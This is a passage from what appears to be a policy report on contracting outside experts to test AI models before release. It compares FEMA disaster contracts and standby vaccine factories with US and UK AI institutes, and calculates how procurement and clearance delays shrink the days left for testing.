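The weeks around October 1, when the US fiscal year begins, are the riskiest. Congress often hasn't passed a full budget by then, and agencies may have to work with temporary funding or close many of their offices. An agency can sign an order that depends on money arriving later, but the contractor normally can't start until it does. Such an order would be of little use to CAISI if a developer had offered access for the first three weeks of October.

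A government shutdown doesn't stop every order. SecureBio's order from NIST took effect on October 17, 2025, the 17th day of a 43-day shutdown. NIST may have used money left from an earlier appropriation, which agencies can spend during a shutdown if it is still available. This is a guess, because NIST's financial records for the order aren't public.

CAISI could prepare for October by placing a standing order in September. Agencies can generally use one year's money for a continuing service that lasts up to twelve months, even if most of the work falls in the next fiscal year. For the four tests in the earlier cost example, CAISI would need to commit $107,200, or about 1% of its annual budget. Its lawyers would first have to confirm that on-call testing counts as a continuing service, because different rules apply to a job with a single end product, such as a report.

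CAISI could also fund the order in stages, as NIST did with Analygence, but it would then have to track how much money was left. If the first payment covered only two tests and a third model arrived, the contractor could stop until NIST added money. Budgeted money may also need further approval before it can be spent. In 2025, NIST needed special approvals from within the Commerce Department for its chemical and biological pool.

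British departments face a similar break at the end of March. Parliament votes their budgets by financial year, and a department can't count on carrying unspent money into April. If AISI expects a model in early April, it should have the new year's money and internal approval for the order in place by the end of March, with only the model's name and the start date left to fill in.

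## How on-call contracts have performed in disasters and health emergencies

Disaster agencies have far more experience than AI institutes with contracts signed in advance. After the hurricanes and wildfires of 2017, two US agencies committed about $4.5 billion through such contracts. In a more recent disaster, a contractor began clearing debris within 48 hours. But officials have also chosen not to use contracts they already had, and most calls to a flood hotline went unanswered because nobody had approved the money for it. Standby vaccine factories did worse, partly because the government paid to build them but not to keep them in practice.

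### FEMA's advance contracts

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates the US government's response to disasters. After failures in the response to Hurricane Katrina, Congress required FEMA in 2006 to set up "advance contracts" for things that survivors need quickly. Most are indefinite-delivery contracts. By June 2018, FEMA had advance contracts for 56 types of goods and services, according to *2017 Disaster Contracting* (2018), an audit of the 2017 disaster response by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Army Corps of Engineers had its own advance contracts for debris removal, temporary roofing and temporary power.

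In response to the 2017 disasters, FEMA placed orders under 72 advance contracts and the Corps under 15.

| Contract spending counted | Amount through advance contracts | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All federal agencies, three hurricanes | $3.8 billion | 46% |
| FEMA and the Corps, California wildfires | $667 million | 86% |
| FEMA and the Corps, hurricanes and wildfires | $4.5 billion | 56% |

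Federal agencies also committed at least $5 billion through contracts awarded after the disasters hit, according to GAO's *2017 Disaster Contracting* (2019). Some of this later contracting was unavoidable because rebuilding takes years and nobody can list every need in advance.

These totals don't show how quickly FEMA placed its orders, but its internal rules give some idea of how much time an advance contract saves. In 2018 FEMA's guidance gave contracting officers 60 days to award a new contract of $150,000 or less after the paperwork describing the job was complete. At that pace, an institute that needed a new contract for one model test would use up two 30-day access windows waiting for the award. In a disaster, a FEMA officer could sometimes tell a construction contractor to start work, and then finish the award documents within three days of the contractor's acceptance.

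### Tarpaulins and meals

FEMA had contracts with three small businesses for tarpaulins to cover damaged roofs. In November 2014 it added a term under which the firms would deliver up to 150,000 tarps within 96 hours of an emergency order. An AI institute might want a similar response time in a testing agreement. But FEMA didn't hold the firms to the deadline, because it didn't expect them to store tarps on its behalf. It mostly used the contracts to refill its own warehouses.

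In 2017 FEMA signed new contracts for tarps before using its existing ones. It recorded in its files that the existing suppliers had reached their capacity, yet it later ordered tarps from one of them, and another bid for the new work. Neither new contractor delivered the tarps FEMA needed, so the extra competition took up staff time during a disaster without adding to the supply.

FEMA had a better reason to go outside its advance contracts for meals, because after Hurricane Harvey its suppliers couldn't make any more that met its nutritional requirements. When Hurricane Maria followed, FEMA relaxed the requirements and held a new competition, which two of the same suppliers won. An institute could have a similar problem if every virologist on its list were busy and it had to accept someone with less experience. Writing the lower standard into the agreement beforehand would save time.

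Contracting officers also lacked clear instructions. Several believed they had to try advance contracts first, but neither FEMA's 2007 strategy nor its desk guide for disaster contracting included this requirement. FEMA also had two inconsistent lists of the contracts, so an officer who checked only one could overlook a suitable contract. The June 2018 list included 58 contracts that were missing from the previous month's training material, which included 26 that were missing from the June list.

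FEMA later fixed these problems, at least formally. In 2020 it instructed officers to use advance contracts first and to explain in the file if they didn't. It also began sending officers a single master list every month, and GAO has closed all nine of its recommendations as implemented. A testing institute has far fewer agreements to track and could list them on one page, with the services each covers, the official who can place orders, the expiry date and the money left.

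### A hotline without money

On July 5, 2025, the day after deadly floods in central Texas, funding ran out for the companies that staffed FEMA's call centers. FEMA had been renewing the funding every 30 days so it could spend less in quiet months, but this time the renewal took five days. Hersher (2025), in *DHS took 5 days to fund Texas flooding hotline, federal records show*, found from contract records and internal call logs that FEMA answered just over 15,000 of about 55,000 calls from survivors between July 6 and 10.

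FEMA's acting head, David Richardson, told Congress that "there was never a lapse in contract". This was true of the umbrella contract, but Christopher Byrne, a retired federal contracting officer who reviewed the orders for Hersher, pointed out that the agency couldn't tell companies to work without money. FEMA got the funding late on July 10, and the call centers then had enough staff again. The contractors could evidently respond quickly once they had a funded order.

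The delay appears to have come from a new approval rule. In June 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem began requiring her personal approval for any contract or grant above $100,000, including task orders under existing contracts. HSGAC Minority staff, who work for Democrats on the Senate's homeland security committee and were critics of the policy, analyzed the department's own log of 1,062 FEMA spending requests. By September 8, Noem had approved about 13% of them, after an average of three weeks. Requests related to the Texas floods took 12 days on average. The three-week average may understate the delay because it leaves out requests that were still waiting.

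A rule like this at the Commerce Department could delay a test that was otherwise ready. A one-month test by ten people would cost about $134,000, so it would need the secretary's approval. CAISI would already have the model while it waited, and a three-week wait would leave nine days of a 30-day window. The $107,200 standing order in the earlier cost example would also need approval, but CAISI could ask for it months ahead. High-level approvals are therefore a reason to prefer one larger order placed early over several urgent ones.

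### Debris contractors with several customers

States, cities and tribes can sign advance contracts of their own. For *Disaster Contracting* (2026), GAO interviewed officials from 16 of these governments about clearing debris. Six had used advance contracts, and five of the six named speed as the greatest benefit. One of these governments had a contractor that started within 48 hours.

Four of the six also had trouble with contractors' capacity. Few companies can clear debris anywhere in the country after a major disaster, and several states may need them at once. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, one state raised the price it would pay per cubic yard, and contractors went there instead of to another state, which had fixed lower rates in its advance contract. Similarly, in 2017, some contractors clearing debris in Texas after Hurricane Harvey didn't honor their contracts in Florida after Hurricane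 Irma.

Evaluators of frontier models could face the same temptation when several clients want them in the week of a big release. A fixed rate agreed in advance protects the institute's budget, but it gives the evaluator a reason to serve a better-paying client first. An availability fee that the institute can withhold would reduce that risk.

Officials from three of the ten governments without advance contracts told GAO that they couldn't afford a base fee for a contractor they might never use. Two of the three also believed that state law prohibited contracts they weren't certain to use.

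### Standby vaccine factories

Vaccines for the 2009 flu pandemic weren't widely available until the virus had spread. In response, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hired two companies and a university in 2012 to set up factories that could switch to emergency production. The factories were supposed to make at least 50 million doses of flu vaccine within four months of a pandemic. HHS spent about $400 million on buildings, equipment and training, and could then buy production through task orders under IDIQ contracts.

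According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), HHS placed only six task orders before COVID-19, worth $33 million in total, or about $4 million a year. One factory received none. Officials estimated that keeping one factory ready cost $30 million to $60 million a year. In 2018, an internal review found two of the factories unused and the third at 7% of its capacity. Private manufacturers could have used the spare capacity, but they worried that the government would push them out in an emergency. HHS avoided officially declaring the factories ready to help other manufacturers because it would then have owed the factories fees it had no money to pay.

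When the pandemic came, the contracts let HHS place orders without a new competition. BioProcess International reported a $628 million order to Emergent BioSolutions on June 1, 2020, and a $265 million order to Texas A&M University on July 27. Both orders reserved factory space for companies developing COVID-19 vaccines. But Emergent had to stop production from April to July 2021 because of cross-contamination, and HHS and the company later agreed to end the contract. The sites made some vaccine ingredients, but their officials couldn't tell whether any ended up in vaccines the public received.

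HHS officials blamed the lack of regular work. They said that without it, the sites couldn't hire enough experienced people or test their equipment properly, and that lessons from making small batches didn't carry over to mass production. These officials had tried and failed to get more funding, so they had a reason to favor this explanation, but it is plausible and also applies to model testing. An evaluator that has only written test questions may struggle the first time it has to run a full test in two weeks. A practice run should involve the whole team and the same deadline as the real job.

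Practice also lets the buyer check whether a supplier is ready. HHS officials found it hard to judge a site's abilities when it wasn't making anything. An institute that pays an evaluator a retainer for a year without giving it any work has the same difficulty.

The European Union has since tried paying for readiness directly. In June 2023, its health and digital agency, HaDEA, signed a framework contract with four vaccine producers, which must keep production lines operational and reserve capacity for 325 million doses a year (HaDEA 2023). In an emergency, the EU gets priority over the producers' other customers. The cost is unclear, because HaDEA's *Area of action 1* lists €160 million as the contract's maximum value, while HaDEA (2022) described the same amount as a yearly budget. The agency signed the contract after the worst of the pandemic, so the response to COVID-19 does not show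 how well it works.

### Why the Corps did better than FEMA

In the 2018 audit, GAO examined ten of FEMA's advance contracts and four of the Corps'. It found no planning or management problems at the Corps. FEMA couldn't find the acquisition plans for four of its ten contracts, and had allowed others to expire before replacements were ready. At least 10 of the 72 advance contracts that FEMA used in 2017 were stopgaps to cover such delays. In 2014, FEMA allowed a contract for disaster workers' telephone and data lines to lapse altogether, and took about six months to arrange another.

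Four contracts are a small sample, and none of the Corps' contracts had yet needed replacing. The Corps also had an easier job because it repeatedly bought the same three services, while FEMA had to maintain contracts for 56 types of goods and services. An AI institute could copy the Corps by preparing order forms and prices for the two or three tests it runs most often, even if it defines the agreement's scope broadly.

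The Corps still had difficulty when the work changed. Its debris contracts were broad enough to cover wildfires, but it had mainly used them after hurricanes, when it often paid by volume. Wildfire debris had to be priced by weight and wrapped to prevent contamination. A testing contract could have the same weakness if it covered biological risks in general but set prices only for experts' time, because it would have no price for laboratory work if a test required it. Both agencies also had to raise the ceilings on some contracts during the response.

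Skilled contracting staff matter too, but training them isn't always enough. GAO's September 2026 audit, *Disaster Contracting*, examined the rule that agencies should prefer local businesses after a disaster. Three FEMA contracting officers had misidentified the local area despite training on the rule. Staff shortages make such problems worse, and HHS officials estimated in 2022 that they had half the contracting staff they needed. An institute could have its contracting officer place a small real order once or twice a year to test both the officer's knowledge of the ordering steps and the evaluator's readiness.

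### Differences between disasters and model tests

Many of the things FEMA buys, such as tarps, are about the same from any competent supplier, so FEMA can add suppliers when the first ones run out. Testing specialists aren't interchangeable in this way, so shortages are likely to be worse in model testing than they were for disaster agencies, and paying for availability matters more.

FEMA's tarp contracts were little use for immediate delivery but worked tolerably for restocking, since FEMA can store tarps. NIST's orders for building tests could be valuable in the same way, because an institute can keep automated tests ready for the next model.

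Disaster agencies sometimes need permission to work, as AI testing institutes do. After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, the Army Corps of Engineers had to get signed forms from property owners before it cleared debris from their land. The Corps could work on the next lot if one owner refused, but a developer's refusal stops the whole test.

In some ways the institute has an easier task than FEMA. It may need four specialists for two weeks, while FEMA had to find hundreds of thousands of tarps. Developers also plan their releases and could warn the institute weeks ahead without handing over the model. FEMA gets a few days' notice of a hurricane and none of an earthquake. With that earlier warning, the institute could ask evaluators to keep the right people free and get the money approved before it has access to the model.

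### What agencies fail to record about buying AI

FEMA could correct its mistakes partly because auditors had documented them in detail. Agencies keep much poorer records of what they learn from buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and GSA. None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned, because their policies didn't require it. Government-wide guidance from April 2025 calls on agencies to share these lessons, including useful contract clauses, through an online collection run by GSA.

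Some of the lost information was about how well the systems worked. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing storm damage didn't reliably tell different types of homes apart. They told the supplier but didn't record the problem, and FEMA then kept the supplier for another 12 months. VA dropped a tool for detecting suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers because its improvement was too small to justify its cost. VA didn't document the lessons for its other suicide-prevention projects.

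The audit also shows a risk of reusing old contracts. FEMA wanted AI software to help communities plan for natural hazards, but would have missed its deadlines if it had awarded a new contract. It used an existing one, which was faster but limited the AI terms it could add, so it couldn't require the supplier to test the software after the award. CAISI could have a similar problem with CAPSS, whose terms NIST settled before it had an AI institute. Those terms may not cover matters such as who can see an unreleased model, so CAISI should check them before it needs to place an urgent order.

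Officials at the Pentagon's Maven project, which uses AI to analyze images for potential military targets, gave small contracts to several AI companies and tested their products before making larger purchases. An institute could try out evaluators the same way, by paying three or four to test an older model and comparing how soon they started and what they found.

The auditors looked mainly at agencies buying AI to use and didn't review specific Commerce Department purchases, so their findings don't show how well NIST documents its testing contracts. But the public record of those contracts has a similar gap, since it doesn't show when NIST asked for quotations for the Analygence and SecureBio orders. If NIST published those dates and the day each contractor's staff began work, other institutes could base their plans on actual ordering times.

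## From access to testing: a day-by-day calculation

Suppose CAISI receives a model 30 days before its release and wants outside biologists to test it for $350,000. At agencies' usual speed, none of the five main ways of hiring the biologists would leave any days for testing. If CAISI prepared well, it could have about three weeks to test with a standing order or an IDIQ contract, and 10 to 15 days with a basic ordering agreement. If AISI ran a British mini-competition for the same test, it would have five days at most.

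### The formula

The calculation uses four numbers, all in calendar days. W is the access window. C is the time from the model's arrival until a contractor has an order and can start work. A is the time the developer and the institute take to clear the contractor's staff to use the model. R is the time the institute needs at the end to report the results while the developer and officials can still act on them.

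If the institute places the order first and then clears the staff, the time left is:

testing days = W − C − A − R

If it does both at once, only the slower step counts:

testing days = W − max(C, A) − R

If the window is 30 days and it takes ten days to order, six to clear access and four to report, the first formula gives ten testing days and the second gives 16. The difference equals the shorter of the ordering and access times, so working on both in parallel helps most when both are slow.

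An institute can only work in parallel if it knows whom to clear. It knows the team on the first day with a standing order, but in a competition it doesn't know the winner until the end, so it has to wait or ask the developer to clear people from every likely bidder. Clearing every likely bidder might be manageable with the five organizations in NIST's biological testing pool, but not in a competition open to anyone. The first formula is therefore safer for planning competed orders.

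The examples below assume five days for A and three for R, and both figures are fairly optimistic. Transluce waited at least 18 days between announcing its agreement with OpenAI and getting access, and biologists who disagree about a model's answers could easily need more than three days to agree on a report.

### Published times for orders

The best figures come from GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024), which covers Defense Department contracts and orders above $250,000 in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. For purchases between $250,000 and $10 million, the median time from the request for offers to signature was 18 days for an order under an existing contract and 90 days for a new contract.

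The 18-day figure understates how long it takes to order expert work. The Defense Logistics Agency, which mostly buys supplies in bulk, placed nearly a third of all the orders GAO counted. It issued almost 90% of them on the day of the request, often with automated systems. For orders in the same price range, the medians were 35 days at the Air Force, 47 at the Army and 48 at the Navy, which are better guides for a job that needs biologists. All these figures start from the agency's request for offers, so they exclude the time spent on market research and on describing the work.

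Direct awards, which skip competition, took a median of 35 days in 2022, compared with 31 for competed awards. The two groups contain different kinds of purchases, so a particular direct award may still save time, but the officer has to negotiate a price with a supplier that knows it has no rival.

Civilian agencies plan for similar delays. The Interior Business Center, a federal office that buys on behalf of other agencies, aims to place competed orders of up to $10 million in 45 to 120 days, and sole-source orders of up to $700,000 in 30 to 45 days. It starts counting when it accepts a complete request. These targets are probably old, because they use a $150,000 threshold that the government has since raised twice.

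Other planning figures vary widely. Marine Corps Installations West's *Procurement Administrative Lead Time* allows 150 days for a commercial service of this size. An Army planning table archived in 2012, *Procurement Acquisition Lead Time (PALT)*, gives 5 to 45 days for an order under an IDIQ contract with a single holder.

Orders may be somewhat faster now than in GAO's figures, which predate recent rule changes. In *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06*, Bradley (2025) told the Commerce Department's contracting staff to apply the overhauled federal rules in full by January 15, 2026. According to the memorandum, a task order needs significantly less work before award than a new contract, and acquisition plans no longer have to contain a fixed set of elements.

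NIST has placed an order for almost exactly the price in this example, though for AI software tools rather than model testing. According to HigherGov's *Delivery Order 1333ND25FNB100159* (2025), NIST placed the $345,463 order under an IDIQ contract, and Prometheus Computing was the only bidder. The order was in the federal records by September 11, 2025, and work started on September 15. The date of NIST's request isn't public, so the full ordering time is unknown. But at least four days passed between the recording of the order and the start of work, a delay that would matter far more in a two-week access window than in this six-month software job.

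### Values for C

The table gives an ordinary and a fast value for each route. The ordinary values mostly come from real purchases. The fast ones are what an institute might achieve if it prepared well and nothing went wrong.

| Route | Ordinary C | Where it comes from | Fast C | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New open competition | 90 days | Observed: Defense Department median for new contracts | 45 days | Assumption: low end of the Interior Business Center's goal for commercial purchases |
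| Competed order under a BOA | 64 days | Observed: longest possible time for SecureBio's order | 12 days | Legal minimum of 10 if a trade agreement applies, plus 2 assumed |
| IDIQ task order | 35 days | Observed: Air Force median | 5 days | Assumption: low end of the old Army range |
| UK mini-competition | 66 days | Observed 56, plus legal minimum of 10 | 22 days | Observed 12, plus legal minimum of 10 |
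| Standing order or direct award | 30 days | Assumption: low end of the Interior Business Center's goal for sole-source orders | 2 days | Assumption: standing order already signed and funded |

The 90-day figure for a new competition is optimistic, since NIST took 134 days to set up its biological testing pool. For commercial services outside trade agreements, an agency only has to give bidders a reasonable time to reply, so the delay doesn't come from a legal minimum.

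Under the notice rules in *FAR Overhaul*, an agency must normally advertise purchases above $20,000. Task orders are exempt but BOA orders aren't, so CAISI would normally have to post its request publicly instead of just emailing the five holders. Exemptions cover cases such as when a notice would unavoidably compromise national security.

For purchases of $350,000 or less, the officer can set a short deadline for replies unless a trade agreement covers the work. If one does, bidders get at least ten days, or 40 if the agency left the purchase out of its annual forecast. CAISI could therefore lose the whole access window if "biological testing of AI models" is missing from the forecast.

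The two values for Britain come from AISI's slowest and quickest known purchases through a dynamic purchasing system. A mini-competition under a framework agreement could be quicker, because the ten-day minimum wouldn't apply.

### Days left for testing

With the ordinary values, no route leaves any days for testing. Even the shortest, a direct award, takes 30 days and uses up the entire window before the biologists start.

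The next table uses the fast values, with five days to clear access and three to report. The first number in each cell is for working in sequence and the second for working in parallel. Zero means the other steps fill or overrun the window.

| Route | C | 30-day window | 14-day window | 7-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New open competition | 45 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Competed order under a BOA | 12 | 10 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
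| IDIQ task order | 5 | 17 / 22 | 1 / 6 | 0 / 0 |
| UK mini-competition | 22 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Standing order or direct award | 2 | 20 / 22 | 4 / 6 | 0 / 0 |

In a 30-day window, a fast IDIQ order is nearly as good as a standing order. If the institute clears access while it places the order, the two are equally good, because the biologists can't start until day 5 either way. Once ordering takes no longer than clearance, the institute gains nothing by ordering faster and should work on speeding up clearance instead.

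A BOA could still support a useful test in a 30-day window, but not in a 14-day one. The British route leaves at most five days for testing, and only if the developer agrees to clear people from several bidders before AISI has chosen one.

No route works in a seven-day window under these assumptions. Clearance and reporting together take eight days, so the institute would have no time to test even if it could place the order instantly.

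The number of days also limits how much of the $350,000 an institute could sensibly spend. At $670 a day, the rate NIST paid Analygence, $350,000 would pay for about 520 days of work. The best case of 22 calendar days includes about 16 working days, so CAISI would need 33 biologists at once to spend it all. If they charged three times as much, it would still need 11. With six calendar days, or about four working days, ten experts would cost $26,800 at Analygence's rate. They could grade the model's answers to questions written beforehand and look further into the strangest answers, but they couldn't run a laboratory study from scratch.

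An institute with a short window should therefore place a much smaller order for the test itself and spend the rest of the money earlier, on writing questions and practicing with older models. The smaller order may also be easier to place. The Marine Corps office allows 30 days for purchases under $250,000, a fifth of the time it allows for larger service purchases, but 30 days is still too long. An agency may not split one large job into several orders just to stay below a threshold.

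### Preparing before the model arrives

To bring C down to between one and three days, the institute has to finish almost all of the contracting work in advance. The Interior Business Center won't start counting until it has an approved funding document, a cost estimate, a description of the work and a record of market research. An institute that starts collecting these when the model arrives has already lost time that the published figures don't count. It would need to do the following beforehand:

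- Write a template work statement for a biological test, with blanks for the model's name, the dates and the number of expert days. The contracting officer and the scientists should both approve it.
- Agree daily rates with each supplier for each kind of expert, and keep the cost estimate on file. The officer then only has to multiply the rates by the days.
- Reserve the money. The Interior Business Center warns that funding documents can take up to seven business days to process, which is about a third of the working days in a 30-day window.
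- Name a contracting officer who will place the order and a second who can sign if the first is away. Both should know roughly when developers expect to release models.
- Sign confidentiality terms with the experts and get the developer's approval for each of them by name. This mainly shortens A, but it also keeps a dispute over the terms from holding up the order.
- Make the order take effect on the day it is signed, so that the contractor doesn't wait for a start date the following week.

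These steps can reduce C to three days only if the institute doesn't have to invite public bids. They work for a standing order, for an IDIQ order small enough that the officer can choose from information on file, and for a British framework with a single supplier or a rotation of suppliers. They would make a BOA competition easier to run, but if a trade agreement applied, the institute would still have to give bidders ten days.

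Suppose CAISI has done all this and a model arrives on a Monday, seven days before release. That day, the contracting officer issues the instruction under a standing order while the developer opens accounts for biologists it approved months ago, so C and A are one day each. If the biologists can report in two days instead of three, they have four days for testing. The formula counts weekends, so they would test from Tuesday to Friday and write the report on Saturday and Sunday.

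### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts with the fast IDIQ order in a 30-day window and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Testing days in sequence | Testing days in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 17 | 22 |
| Ordering takes 35 days, the Air Force median | 0 | 0 |
| Ordering takes 18 days, the median for the whole Defense Department | 4 | 9 |
| Clearing access takes 18 days | 4 | 9 |
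| The developer has cleared everyone beforehand | 22 | 22 |
| Reporting takes seven days | 13 | 18 |
| The window is 14 days | 1 | 6 |

The time to place the order matters most, because its plausible values range from a couple of days to several months. The evidence for its fast end is also weaker than for any other value. Without the request dates for NIST's AI testing orders, outsiders cannot tell whether the time to place one has ever come close to five days.

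A day's delay in clearance does as much damage as a day's delay in ordering. The institute has less control over clearance, because a voluntary agreement lets the developer take as long as it likes. The length of the window matters almost as much, and the developer mostly controls that too. Reporting time matters less in a 30-day window, but it could take up nearly half of a seven-day one.

The price in the example is exactly at the simplified acquisition threshold. If it were one dollar higher, an officer placing an IDIQ order would have to notify every holder, which might add three or four days.

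Crossing the threshold could cause a longer delay under a BOA. If the agency didn't treat the work as a commercial service, bidders would normally get at least 30 days to respond, or 45 for research and development, and no time would remain for testing. NIST described its biological testing pool as commercial, which avoids those minimums, but an institute setting up a new pool should settle this classification at the start.

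The threshold rises to $1 million for purchases that help defend against certain kinds of attack, according to the Federal Register (2025). A routine test of a new model would be hard to describe that way, so an institute shouldn't count on the higher threshold. It would do better to plan a test costing about $300,000, which leaves some room if the biologists' quotation is higher than expected.
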